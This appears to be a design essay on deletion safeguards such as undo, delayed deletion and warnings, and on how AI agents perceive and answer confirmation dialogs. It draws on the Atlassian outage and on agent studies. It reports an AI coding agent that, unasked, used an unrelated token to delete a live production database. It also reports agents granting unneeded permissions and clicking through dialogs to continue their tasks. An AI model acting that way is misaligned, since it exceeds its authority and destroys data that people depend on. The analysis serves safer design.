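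An email can't be reversed in this way once it has left, so Gmail uses a delayed commit, in which the software waits a few seconds before carrying out the command. When the user clicks Send, Gmail displays the usual confirmation with an "Undo" link but holds the message. If she clicks the link in time, the draft reopens. Otherwise, the message goes out, even if her browser has crashed.

Michael Leggett, the designer who announced Gmail's undo-send feature, had sent an email to the wrong Larry. In *New in Labs*, Leggett (2009) theorized that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. He gave no measurements, though he said the feature had saved him several times. Five seconds is still the default, but users can choose 10, 20 or 30, according to Levine (2023) in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*.

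Leggett also mentioned messages he regretted the next morning. A delay long enough to catch those would make email useless for anything urgent, so a delayed commit can protect only against errors people notice almost immediately.

An undo message for a deletion can stay longer, because nobody is waiting for the deletion to finish. Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, used to remove these messages after a set time unless the user had a screen reader on. According to Flutter's *SnackBar with action no longer auto-dismisses*, messages with a button now stay until the user dismisses them, unless the developer chooses otherwise. This helps people who read slowly or were looking elsewhere. But people who have to clear a message after every deletion may learn to do it without reading, as they do with dialogs.

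### Raskin's case for undo

Aza Raskin's objection to typed names was part of a broader argument against warnings, which he made in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an article in the web design magazine A List Apart. He argued that people form habits whether they want to or not, so closing a window and clicking "Okay" becomes a single gesture. This is useful most of the time, because nobody wants to think about the same question every day. But when "Okay" is the wrong answer, the person has clicked it before realising.

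He rejected louder warnings because people would only want to get rid of them sooner. He concluded that designers should expect errors and let people reverse them, since no warning can guarantee that people stop and think.

Salon (2000) reports that Raskin's father, Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, had made the same point about questions such as "Do you really want to empty your trash?"

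The younger Raskin's model was Gmail, which had both an undo link and a trash folder for messages people wanted back later. His counterexample was Google Calendar, which at the time asked for confirmation but had no undo. He sometimes deleted the wrong event and then couldn't work out which one he had lost. Undo would have solved this problem too, because it restores an event without the user having to know which one is missing.

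He gave no data, and his case against warnings is too sweeping, given how well retyping worked in the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. But his case for undo doesn't depend on warnings being useless. In the small company example, staff delete 1,000 items a year, five of them by mistake. If a dialog takes three seconds to answer, they spend 50 minutes a year on dialogs and still miss some of the errors. With undo, the 995 correct deletions need no extra step, and reversing the five mistakes takes five minutes in total if the staff notice them all in time and each takes a minute.

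Undo would probably have saved HTTPie's stars too, since the maintainer tried to reverse the change when he saw the damage. But GitHub deleted the stars outright instead of hiding them first.

Readers of A List Apart pointed out cases where undo is harder. One used a shared text editor and sometimes deleted other people's words by accident. If a colleague has since typed in the same place, it isn't obvious what undo should restore or who should be allowed to use it. Others raised concerns about storage, development costs and privacy, since people sometimes delete a file because they want it gone. Another reader suggested telling users how long they could still undo the deletion, so they would know when the data was really gone.

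### Errors noticed too late

The same reader claimed that people almost always notice within a second or two that they have wrongly destroyed their work. That is probably too optimistic. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, a laboratory study, people answered under time pressure and then judged whether they had been right. They got 18.3 per cent of the answers wrong and recognised 69.1 per cent of those errors, so they missed about three in ten even when asked. This is only a rough guide to deletion, because a missing file may be easier to notice than a wrong answer.

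Experience may not help either. *Reducing number entry errors* argues that skilled users pay less attention to routine outcomes, so they are more likely to overlook a slip until it does harm. Someone who deletes files all day may ignore the undo message for the same reason she ignores the dialog.

How soon people notice a mistaken deletion depends partly on the error. The support worker who deletes a customer's order from her junk folder may realise as the message disappears, in time to press "Undo". The accountant who deletes the Hall Ltd folder instead of Hale Ltd might notice if the undo message names the folder. Otherwise, she will probably find out when she next needs the Hall Ltd folder, and can restore it from the trash.

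People usually take longer to notice memory lapses and mistakes. The office manager who forgot to copy the contracts has no reason to look for them until somebody asks for one. If the accountant deletes Hale Ltd because she wrongly believes it has closed its account, the undo message will only confirm that the software did what she wanted. She may discover her error when the client calls a month later. Two-step deletion still lets her recover the folder then if the timer hasn't run out.

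Rarely used records are most at risk because the recovery period can end before anyone notices they are gone. Suppose a company opens its tax folder on one day each year, and someone deletes it on a random day. The chance that anyone looks for it within 30 days is 30/365, or about 8 per cent. Within GitHub's 90 days, the chance is about 25 per cent. Keeping everything for a year would solve this, but the extra storage costs money. In *Group and project deletions*, its plan for the redesign, GitLab estimated that lengthening its period from 7 to 30 days would require about four times as much storage for deleted projects.

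### Skipping the hidden state

People can also lose the protection by permanently deleting the item early. Someone who always empties the trash after deleting a file has made both steps a single habit. Services give people a reason to do this when they count files in the trash toward a storage limit, as Google Drive does. A user who has run out of space may empty the whole trash to get rid of one large video, and lose a contract she deleted by accident that morning.

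A command for immediate deletion creates a similar risk, but designers often add one because users ask for it. When GitLab first introduced delayed deletion for some paying customers, those customers could not delete projects immediately. GitLab's *Project soft delete should only occur if soft delete is enabled* collects their complaints. One person asked how to avoid the delay if somebody had posted confidential information, and another was frustrated that "deleted" items stayed around for seven days.

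GitLab (2023) described a design in which owners on paid plans could permanently delete a project immediately by repeating the deletion steps. This met the need for quick deletion, but an impatient user could repeat the steps without considering whether she might want the project back.

In a later plan, GitLab weighs removing the option for everyone except administrators. Fewer people would lose data by accident, and support staff would have less work. But users would have less control over their own data, and someone who had published a password by mistake would have to wait for an administrator. GitLab.com's current rule favours preventing accidents. That seems reasonable for most projects, since a leaked password can usually be changed and a destroyed project may be gone for good. Leaked medical records would be a much harder case.

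A program can skip the hidden state too, by calling the delete command directly. On servers that companies run themselves, GitLab still accepts a "permanently_remove" instruction, but only for a project that somebody has already marked for deletion, and only if the program also supplies the project's full path. Supplying the path is like typing a confirmation, but a script that reads paths from a list can do it for a thousand projects as easily as for one. An AI agent could send the same instruction.

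### The Atlassian outage

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track work, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Each customer has a "site" that contains its Atlassian products. In April 2022, the company tried to delete an obsolete app called Insight from the sites that still had it, but deleted 883 entire sites instead.

Atlassian (2022) explains that the error began with a misunderstanding between two teams. The team that requested the deletion supplied the IDs of the sites instead of the IDs of the apps. The deletion command accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whichever app or site the ID belonged to, without first warning which of the two it would delete.

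Atlassian had several checks, but none compared the numbers with what the staff meant to delete. A colleague reviewed the script but focused on which command it called and how. Engineers also ran it in a test environment, where the customers' numbers didn't exist. Then they ran it on 30 real sites, where it correctly removed only the app because somebody had collected those 30 numbers before the misunderstanding. That trial probably made everyone more confident in the other numbers, which it hadn't tested.

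The script could either mark data for deletion, so that staff could recover it, or delete it permanently, which the company sometimes has to do for legal reasons. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes Atlassian's technology chief as saying that staff ran the script in the wrong mode, permanent deletion, as well as with the wrong numbers. Either error alone would probably have done much less damage. Permanent deletion with the right numbers would have destroyed an app that Atlassian wanted to remove anyway, and the recoverable mode would only have hidden the sites if the numbers were wrong.

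The script started at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and finished 23 minutes later. The sites it deleted belonged to 775 customers. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard procedure to delete them. The first sign of trouble was a customer's support request at 07:46. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then, and nearly 600 were still live. But Atlassian didn't connect the request with the script until 08:53, almost an hour after the script had finished.

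The deletion also made it harder for customers to report the loss. To send a support request, they normally had to log in and give their site's address, but most no longer had a valid one. Atlassian had also lost many customers' contact details, because it stored these with the sites.

The company had backups, but it had never prepared to restore hundreds of sites at once. Each database held many customers' data, so engineers couldn't roll a whole database back without affecting the other customers in it. At first, they created a new site for each deleted one and copied the old data into it. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch, partly because every new site had a new identification number, and engineers had to replace the old number throughout the customer's records.

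Atlassian calculated that this method would take three weeks. On 9 April, it proposed recreating the deleted records with their old numbers, which removed more than half of the steps and cut the time to restore a site to about 12 hours. The engineers restored 112 sites by the first method and 771 by the second. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April, after up to 14 days without them.

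Most customers lost at most the five minutes of data before the deletion. For 57 customers, Atlassian initially restored some databases to an older state and later recovered the rest of the data. Two-step deletion would probably have made the outage much shorter, because the old records and numbers would still have been in place. It wouldn't have prevented the outage, since customers presumably couldn't have used a hidden site either.

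After the outage, Atlassian blocked bulk deletion of sites and promised to make all deletions of customer data recoverable for a set period. It also planned to try each new deletion on its own sites first, and to test that staff could restore the data before deleting any. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of internal services that could delete data and was preparing a control called "Site Delayed Deletion". These changes are sensible, but a delay only helps if staff can't switch it off by choosing the wrong mode.

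### Who has to notice

Two-step deletion can work even if no one reads a warning, but someone has to notice the loss before the recovery period ends, know that the item can be restored, and either have permission to restore it or reach someone who does.

The person who gave the command is often unlikely to notice a mistake. If she deleted the wrong folder, she thinks the right one is gone and has no reason to look in the trash. A colleague who uses the folder is more likely to notice that it is gone, but only if moving it to the trash changes what he sees.

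Google Drive does a poor job of alerting a file's other users when its owner puts it in the trash. People with access can still open the file until Drive permanently deletes it. This spares them an interruption if the owner restores it, but a colleague who uses the file every day may see nothing wrong for 30 days and then find it gone. GitLab blocks changes to a project that is pending deletion, so anyone still working on it should discover the problem the next time they try to save a change.

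GitLab's plan also includes an email when someone deletes a project and a second email seven days before the deletion becomes permanent. The second email could help people catch a mistake that nobody noticed at first, if it reaches someone who still needs the project. If a script or an AI agent deleted the project under an employee's account and the warning went only to that account, the people who depend on the project might never see the warning.

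## What an agent perceives of a warning

A warning can influence an AI agent only if the program running the agent passes it on to the model. A person looking at a screen sees a button's colour, position and wording together. An agent may get all of these or only one, depending on whether it reads screenshots, the page's code or a text description of the page, or sends commands straight to the service.

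### One button through four channels

Suppose the shop manager wants an agent to delete "Catalogue 2026", the finished project in her planning app. The red "Delete project" button is at the bottom of the project's settings, under the heading "Danger Zone". It opens a dialog whose final button stays inactive until someone types the project's name.

An agent that works from screenshots receives nearly everything the manager would see. The model gets a picture and responds with the coordinates of a point to click. The picture shows the red, the gap between the button and its neighbours, and the wording if the text is sharp enough to read. It usually covers only one screenful, so it leaves out a heading that has scrolled off the top. If the chosen point is slightly too low, the click may land on the next button, so generous spacing helps an agent for the same reason it helps a hurried person.

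Other agents read the page's HTML, the code that tells the browser what to display. The button might appear there as `<button class="danger">Delete project</button>`. The agent doesn't get the exact shade of red, which is usually in a separate style file, but it does get the class name "danger", which links the button to its style. That word may be clearer to a language model than a patch of red. But developers choose class names for their own use, so the same button in another app might have the class "btn-7". The code shows the order of the buttons but not the distance between them. It may also contain the text of a dialog that the page hasn't opened yet, so the agent could read the warning before clicking anything.

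Many agents use the accessibility tree, the text description of a screen's elements that software provides for screen readers. In this form, the manager's dialog might shrink to four lines:

- dialog "Delete project?"
- text box "Type Catalogue 2026 to confirm"
- button "Cancel"
- button "Delete project", disabled

An accessibility tree leaves out a warning's red colour, and it includes a warning icon only if the developer gave the icon a text description. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read code or accessibility trees as precise planners that lack visual awareness. Such an agent typically chooses an element by a short reference, such as "e5", so it can't miss by a few pixels, but it can still choose the wrong element. If a list of twenty projects has a "Delete" button in every row, the tree may contain twenty buttons with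 the same name, and the agent has to work out from the surrounding lines which one belongs to "Catalogue 2026".

In the fourth channel, the agent doesn't use the page. A service's programming interface, or API, accepts written commands from other programs, and a command line accepts them from a terminal window. To delete something through an API, the agent sends the command's name, the target's identification number and a token, which is a secret string that works like a password.

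Any warning then has to be in the documentation or in the service's reply. Railway hosts other companies' software and databases. In April 2026, its documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* gave the command for deleting a volume (the storage space that holds a database) with a one-sentence warning: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." An agent that already knows the command can run it without opening that page.

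Some agents use ready-made tools, which give the model a short description of each command. Glama's *volume_delete* lists a third-party tool for deleting Railway volumes. The tool's description includes a warning-sign character, advice against using the tool for temporary removal, and a reference to a separate backup tool. The model has to supply only the volume's ID.

A command-line program can prompt for confirmation before it acts. The source code of Railway's program includes a confirmation prompt and a two-factor check, which requires a second proof of identity from users who have turned it on. But the delete command also accepts the option "--yes", which conventionally approves such a prompt in advance, so an agent that adds it gives the command and the approval in one line.

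| Part of the warning | Screenshot | Page code | Accessibility tree | API or command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red colour | Visible | Often only a class name | Absent | Absent |
| Position | Visible within one screenful | Order only | Order and grouping | Absent |
| Wording | Readable if sharp and on screen | Present | Present | Command name, documentation or tool description |
| Dialog in the page | Visible | Present, sometimes before it opens | Present | Absent, though a command line may ask a question |
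| Typed name | Box and inactive button visible | Present | Present | Usually an identification number instead |

Agents can combine channels, for example by reading the accessibility tree and looking at a screenshot. A designer rarely knows which channels an agent uses, so the safest place for a warning is in the text. A button labelled "Delete Catalogue 2026" keeps its meaning in all three descriptions of the page.

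### Pop-ups that the model never sees

The dialog in this example is part of the page, but browsers also have dialogs of their own. When a page's code runs `confirm("Delete this project?")`, the browser pauses the page and opens a small window with the buttons OK and Cancel. OK returns `true` to the code and Cancel returns `false`, and the code deletes the project only if it receives `true`.

These windows aren't part of the page's HTML, according to *Automatic popup dismissal*, a help page from the software-testing company mabl. An agent reading the HTML therefore can't find them. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor*, the documentation for the open-source agent Hermes, says that an agent without special handling can't tell that such a dialog is open. The agent's next commands hang or return obscure errors.

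Programmers who write automated tests have long had the same trouble, and many browser-control tools solve it by answering the dialog automatically. Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, cancels all such dialogs unless the programmer has added code to handle them, according to its *Dialogs* documentation.

WebDriver, the web standard for controlling browsers from another program, has a similar default called "dismiss and notify". According to the documentation of Selenium, a testing tool that uses the standard, "notify" means raising an error to report that a dialog appeared and is now closed. An agent can learn about the dialog from that error, but only after the tool has answered the dialog.

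Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, has taken the opposite approach. In a copy of its source code, a component handles all three common browser dialogs "by automatically accepting them". If the agent clicks Delete on the wrong project, the tool accepts the confirmation dialog, so the dialog can't catch the mistake. Passing the dialog's text to the model afterwards wouldn't prevent the deletion.

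Automatic cancelling is safer, but it can be confusing. In *JavaScript Confirm method always dismissed*, a forum post, a tester describes a page that shows a confirmation dialog before finalising some documents. Playwright cancelled the dialog every time, so the page never finalised them. An agent would see a button that does nothing when clicked. It might reasonably conclude that the page is broken and look for another way to finalise the documents, perhaps through the API, which may not require confirmation.

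Some newer tools leave the decision to the agent.

| Tool | What happens by default when a page runs confirm() |
|---|---|
| Playwright library | The tool presses Cancel |
| WebDriver standard | The tool presses Cancel and reports an error |
| Browser Use, in the copied source code | The tool presses OK |
| Vercel's agent-browser, version 0.23.1 | The agent has to accept or dismiss the dialog |
| Playwright's server for AI agents | The agent sees the text and has to answer |
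| Superpowers Chrome, version 2.1.0 | The agent sees the text and has to answer |

A tool's default for one kind of dialog may not apply to another. Vercel's *agent-browser@0.23.1* leaves confirmation questions to the agent but automatically accepts "beforeunload" dialogs, which ask whether to leave a page with unsaved changes. Accepting the dialog leaves the page, so if the agent has half rewritten the shop's delivery terms and then opens another page, it may lose the text without ever receiving the warning.

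Superpowers Chrome is a plug-in that lets agents control the Chrome browser. Its instructions used to tell agents not to trigger dialogs, because an open dialog would freeze the connection. *Superpowers Chrome v2.1.0* (2026) announced in May that agents no longer had to avoid them. The agent now receives the dialog's text, the address of the site that opened it and the choices OK and Cancel.

In both this plug-in and Playwright's server for agents, any other action the agent tries on the page fails until it answers the dialog. Playwright's *Dialogs* page for the server gives the example "Are you sure you want to delete this?" A person who saw that question could look behind the dialog to check which item "this" was. The agent can't take a new screenshot or read the page again until it answers, so it has to rely on what it received earlier. If the dialog named the item, the agent could check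 that name before answering.

Developers can avoid the problem by putting the dialog in the page itself. The team behind Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, recommends against the built-in windows for other reasons, including that they are often used to harm people. It suggests using the HTML "dialog" element to ask the user questions. An agent can find such a dialog the same way it finds the rest of the page, and tools that answer only the browser's own windows will not answer it.

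### What colour does to an agent's clicks

An agent that works from screenshots receives the color red, but that doesn't show how the color affects its behavior. Yu and colleagues measured how an item's appearance affects what four such agents click. They saved pages listing laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news on NPR. On each page, they changed the first item's styling but not its content.

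The researchers made 48 variants, which differed from the original in background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, position, overall size, sharpness or place in the list. They ran each variant 50 times and counted how often the agent clicked the changed item. The agents could scroll up and down before clicking.

Strong background colours raised the item's share of clicks by an average of 11.7 percentage points. GLM-4.1v-9B, a small open model, clicked the item in 28 per cent of trials with its original styling and in 66 per cent with a bright red background (#f44336). The paper reports results for this red but doesn't list it among the seven background colours tested, so the average may not include it.

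The increase for red is too large to be a likely product of chance. The standard error of a percentage based on n trials is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of clicks. With 50 trials, this gives about 6 points for the original and 7 for the red version. The standard error of the difference is then about 9 points, and the observed difference of 38 points is roughly four times as large.

Other colours had very different effects. A green background raised GLM's figure to 77 per cent, but one purple (#9c27b0) cut it to 6 per cent. A different purple (#6f42c1) raised clicks by Qwen3-VL-8B, another small model, from 32 to 55 per cent. Strong colours usually attracted these agents, but a designer couldn't safely predict how a given colour would affect a given model.

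Text colour, including a red (#dc3545), had no consistent effect. On this evidence, a solid red button is more likely to affect an agent's choice than the word "Delete" in red letters.

Across the four agents, moving the item reduced clicks the most. OpenAI's computer-use agent, the only commercial one in the study, clicked the item in 36.4 per cent of trials when it was in its original place and 5.5 per cent when it was in a sidebar. GLM's figure fell from 28 to 3 per cent when the item was last in the list. If agents treat commands the same way, a danger zone's position at the bottom of a page may prevent more stray choices than its colour does.

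Blurring the whole item, including its text, also cut clicks substantially in nearly all cases. Blurring only the picture usually had little effect, though Qwen was an exception. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents relied heavily on text even when they worked from images.

The researchers also used another AI model to check whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned the item. Mentions generally rose with clicks. But the green background raised GLM's clicks from 28 to 77 per cent while its mentions barely changed, at 40 per cent compared with 41. Someone who read the reasoning to find out why the agent had clicked the item would often have found no mention of it.

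The items were products, hotels and news stories, and choosing one did no harm, so the results don't show that red makes agents delete things. Appearance probably matters most when several choices are about equally good. A request to delete "Catalogue 2026" gives the agent a much stronger reason to choose one button over another. Three of the four models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the strongest current models may respond differently.

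Yu and colleagues found that conspicuous items can attract clicks. This matters for red as a deterrent, because a solid red button is conspicuous as well as a warning. But red didn't signal danger in their items, so the results don't show whether it deters clicks when it does. The experiments on people left a similar uncertainty.

A more direct test would show agents a dialog that names the wrong project, so that Cancel is the right answer, and vary only the colour of the Delete button. If agents cancelled more often when the button was red, the colour would be working as a warning. If they cancelled less often, it would be drawing them towards clicking Delete.

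### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

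The agent found that a login credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage its web addresses, without realising that the token could also delete databases. The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

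The command contained the token, the word "volumeDelete" and an ID beginning "3d2c42fb". The agent could not have known from the ID that the volume held the reservations of working businesses. Crane complains that there was no "type DELETE to confirm" step and no question that mentioned the live data on the volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Language models can produce plausible explanations that don't match what caused their actions, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence about its reasoning. If it is accurate, the error was a mistake rather than a slip, since the agent was wrong about what the deletion would destroy.

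Railway's web page had protections that the API lacked. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, describes them in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The page first saves a deletion as a pending change, which the user has to deploy. The software checks that the user is an administrator and asks for two-factor authentication if the account has it. It then emails the administrators and gives them 48 hours to cancel before it destroys the volume.

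It is less clear whether the page also required a typed name in April. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026), a customer reports typing the name into a "Destructive Changes" dialog, but that was in August. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written just after the PocketOS deletion, mentions confirming a deletion and the 48-hour delay but no typed name.

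The delay was the more important difference, because it would have protected the database even if the agent had passed every confirmation. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. But the code Abdelwahab published deletes data immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks a record of the user and the pending change. An API command sent outside the web page's procedure was presumably handled this way. As in the Atlassian outage, the software could delete the same data either recoverably or immediately.

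Eight months earlier, Railway had made deleted volumes recoverable for people using its web page, but deletions through the API remained final. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) acknowledged that deletion had been final until then, and that customers sometimes moved too fast or selected the wrong environment.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a database because of the same gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes on 13 April and deleting the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour period applied only to the web page and that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately".

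The earlier loss that antjanlaban's post describes is very similar to the PocketOS loss, but the post doesn't mention an agent. This makes it harder to blame the PocketOS loss on AI alone. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) argues that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool". That may often be true, but a person who sends commands through an API doesn't see the red button either.

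Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's systems were at fault. Crane argues that every token gave full control. Abdelwahab responds that Railway offered narrower tokens, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. A narrower token limits where an agent can act. Crane also wanted limits on what an agent can do with a token, so that one for web addresses couldn't be used to delete any database.

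Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. Crane blames Railway for keeping them in the same volume as the data, and had to restore PocketOS from a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars that no longer appeared in the system, and Crane helped the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters. Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April.

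Railway then changed the API so that it also waits 48 hours before destroying a volume, and delayed the deletion of backups. This is probably a better remedy than the typed name Crane suggested, because an agent can look up a volume's name with one command and send it back with the next. The name may not help the agent notice an error either. The volume that antjanlaban deleted was called "postgres-volume-vnwG", which doesn't indicate that it held live data. Crane's other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would be stronger as long as the agent couldn't read the messages.

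The new delay protects the data, but the API's response to a successful deletion doesn't mention the delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a customer reports receiving "volumeDelete: true" and then finding the volume still in the list. The customer assumed the command had failed and kept trying until Railway explained that the volume was still in its 48-hour delay. Railway had emailed a link for restoring the volume, but an agent with access only to the API would not have seen the email.

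Repeated attempts can create new risks. alfer-svg, a customer who ran into the same problem, tried six methods, including attaching the volume to a temporary service and deleting the service. The unwanted volume was called "postgres-volume-R-MM", and the same project contained a live database on a volume called "postgres-volume". An agent trying one method after another would have had several chances to choose the wrong volume.

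After learning what had happened, meirelon suggested a reply such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h". This reply would have ended the search at the first attempt. It would also let an agent that had deleted the wrong volume tell its user there was still time to restore it.

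## How agents answer dialogs and where they slip

An agent can read a dialog that names the right item and explains the consequences, and still press the wrong button. Several studies from 2026 measured what agents do when a pop-up interrupts their work or an instruction makes no sense. The results suggest agents usually choose whatever seems to lead back to the task.

### Permission pop-ups on a phone

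The most detailed evidence concerns permission pop-ups, in which phone users decide whether an app may use the microphone, their contacts or their location. Granting a permission destroys nothing, and the user can revoke it later, but the pop-up resembles a deletion dialog in having one button to go ahead and another to refuse.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four AI models (Doubao, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL) on 67 everyday phone tasks, such as setting an alarm or adding an event to a calendar. At the third step of each task, an artificial pop-up replaced the screen. Each model did every task four times, with a different request each time, for a total of 1,072 trials.

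Only one of the four requests was necessary for the task. When the task was to set an alarm, for example, the clock app needed permission to send notifications, or the alarm would never go off. It also asked for the user's location (to update time zones), contacts (to share alarms with friends) and microphone (to stop alarms by voice). The researchers expected a careful agent to refuse these other requests or leave them to the user. Three outside experts reviewed the requests without seeing the results, and a majority agreed in every such case.

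Gemini granted 69 per cent of the unneeded requests, Qwen 56 per cent, Doubao 27 per cent and GPT-5 26 per cent. Gemini granted all of them in the calendar and contacts apps. GPT-5 refused the most sensitive requests in four of the five apps, but it let the clock app use the microphone in 36 per cent of trials.

The agents' instructions didn't mention permissions, and none of their available actions let them ask the user a question. The results therefore show what these models did by default when they had to decide alone. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may decide better.

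### The same pop-up during a different task

Each agent received the wording of the request twice, in a screenshot with numbered buttons and in a text description of the same screen, so trouble reading the screenshot can't explain these results. An agent might still misread the wording, but the researchers also ran experiments that make this unlikely.

In one pop-up, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which a calendar has no obvious reason to do. Agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials when they were working in a music app and in 43 of 56 when they were working in the calendar. GPT-5 granted it in 0 of 12 trials in the music app and 7 of 14 in the calendar. The pop-up was identical in both cases, so any trouble reading it should have affected both tasks equally.

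A second pop-up gave a similar result. The contacts app asked for access to the user's files, and the agents granted it in 9 of 44 trials during a music task and 49 of 60 during a contacts task.

The researchers also kept the task the same and changed only the name of the app making the request. During a calendar task, the agents granted 26 of 32 requests from the calendar app and none of 32 from the music app. During a music task, they granted 12 of 32 requests from the music app and 9 of 32 from the calendar app, with Gemini granting eight of those nine.

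Apart from Gemini, the agents seem to have checked whether the app was part of the task more than whether the task needed the permission. That check gives some protection against an unrelated app, but very little when the right app requests more access than the task needs. The accountant who clicked on Hall Ltd had a similar problem with a dialog she expected.

Three of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. While adding a note to a calendar event, Gemini called the request for contacts "a bit odd" and could find no connection with the task, but concluded that it had to agree in order to proceed. In another trial it wrote "There's no way around it", although the same screen had a button for refusing.

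Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the choice, and the researchers use it only as illustration. If it is accurate, Gemini made a mistake rather than a slip, because it pressed the button it meant to press but wrongly believed it had to. A sentence saying that the task can continue without the permission might correct that belief, but a larger or redder warning wouldn't.

### Telling agents to check first

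The researchers then tried adding instructions. A short version told the agent to ask itself whether the task required the permission. A structured version told it to identify the task and the permission, judge whether the permission was strictly necessary, and click Deny if it wasn't. The table shows the percentage of requests each model granted.

| Model | No instruction: needed | No instruction: unneeded | Short: needed | Short: unneeded | Structured: needed | Structured: unneeded |
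|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 25.6 | 34.9 | 2.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Doubao | 74.2 | 26.8 | 68.2 | 15.7 | 27.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen | 95.5 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 100.0 | 69.2 | 94.0 | 22.7 | 31.8 | 0.0 |

The structured instruction almost eliminated unneeded grants, which is further evidence that the agents could read the pop-ups. But it also made them refuse most of the permissions they needed. GPT-5 never let the clock send notifications, so its users' alarms would not have rung. The word "strictly" may partly explain these refusals, since a phone can store an alarm without permission to sound it.

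Under another instruction, agents had to consider whether the app could deliver the result the user expected, with the alarm as an example. With this instruction, Gemini granted 70 per cent of the needed permissions and only 3.5 per cent of the unneeded ones. GPT-5 still granted 31 per cent of the needed ones.

Gemini did well with worked examples in a small test of eight calendar tasks, granting all eight needed permissions and none of the eight unneeded ones. However, one of the examples in its instructions, a calendar's request to send reminders, was nearly the same as the case it then had to judge.

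Excessive refusal would probably do less harm with deletions, since the user can ask again. But a user who has to ask three times for every deletion may try to turn the instruction off.

### When there is no "Close" button

Agents sometimes decline what a dialog proposes. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted 152 tasks in Android apps with battery warnings, update prompts, crashes and similar events. When an update prompt offered "Install Now" and "Close", the agents typically chose "Close" and continued the task.

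The researchers then removed the "Close" button, so the agent had to install the update and find its way back. AgentCPM-GUI, a small model trained to operate phones, completed 82 per cent of its tasks when it could dismiss the pop-up and 9 per cent when it couldn't. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, fell from 96 to 41 per cent. These figures include only tasks the agent could complete without an interruption, so the tasks weren't too hard for it.

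An agent that closes update prompts and grants permissions may in both cases be choosing the quickest way back to its task. If the task includes a deletion and a dialog asks for confirmation, the quickest way back is to click Delete, even if the dialog names the wrong project.

Tests that count only finished tasks can reward agents for granting permissions without reading the dialogs. In D-GARA, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed every task interrupted by a permission dialog that they could complete without the interruption. But in the example Chen and colleagues give, a map app closes when the agent refuses to share the user's location, and an agent that granted every permission would do well on such tasks.

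*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models and some human volunteers on 236 tasks. The researchers introduced ten kinds of problems, including pop-ups, clicks that landed in the wrong place and screens that stopped responding. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. A dash means the researchers didn't run that test.

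| Condition | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trouble | 94.1 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 65.3 |
| Pop-ups and other interruptions | 94.1 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 55.1 |
| False or outdated view of the screen | – | 66.9 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Displaced click | 94.1 | 69.9 | 68.6 | – |
| Unresponsive screen | 93.2 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 50.0 |

Pop-ups lowered each of these three models' scores by about ten percentage points but did not lower people's scores. The scores also overstate the models' reliability, because each model had three attempts at a task and needed only one success. If an agent deletes the wrong project on its first attempt, succeeding on the third does not make up for the loss to the owner.

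More reasoning didn't help Qwen3-VL-8B much in coping with trouble. The version that reasons at length before acting completed more tasks overall than the version that doesn't, but trouble reduced its score by 6.1 points on average, compared with 5.8 for the other.

Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B, a small phone agent, on tasks with interruptions, and its success rate on such tasks rose from 43 to 54 per cent. Ordinary training raised it only to 45 per cent. But training the agent to handle a repeating cycle of screens raised its success on that problem by less than one percentage point.

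### Instructions that make no sense

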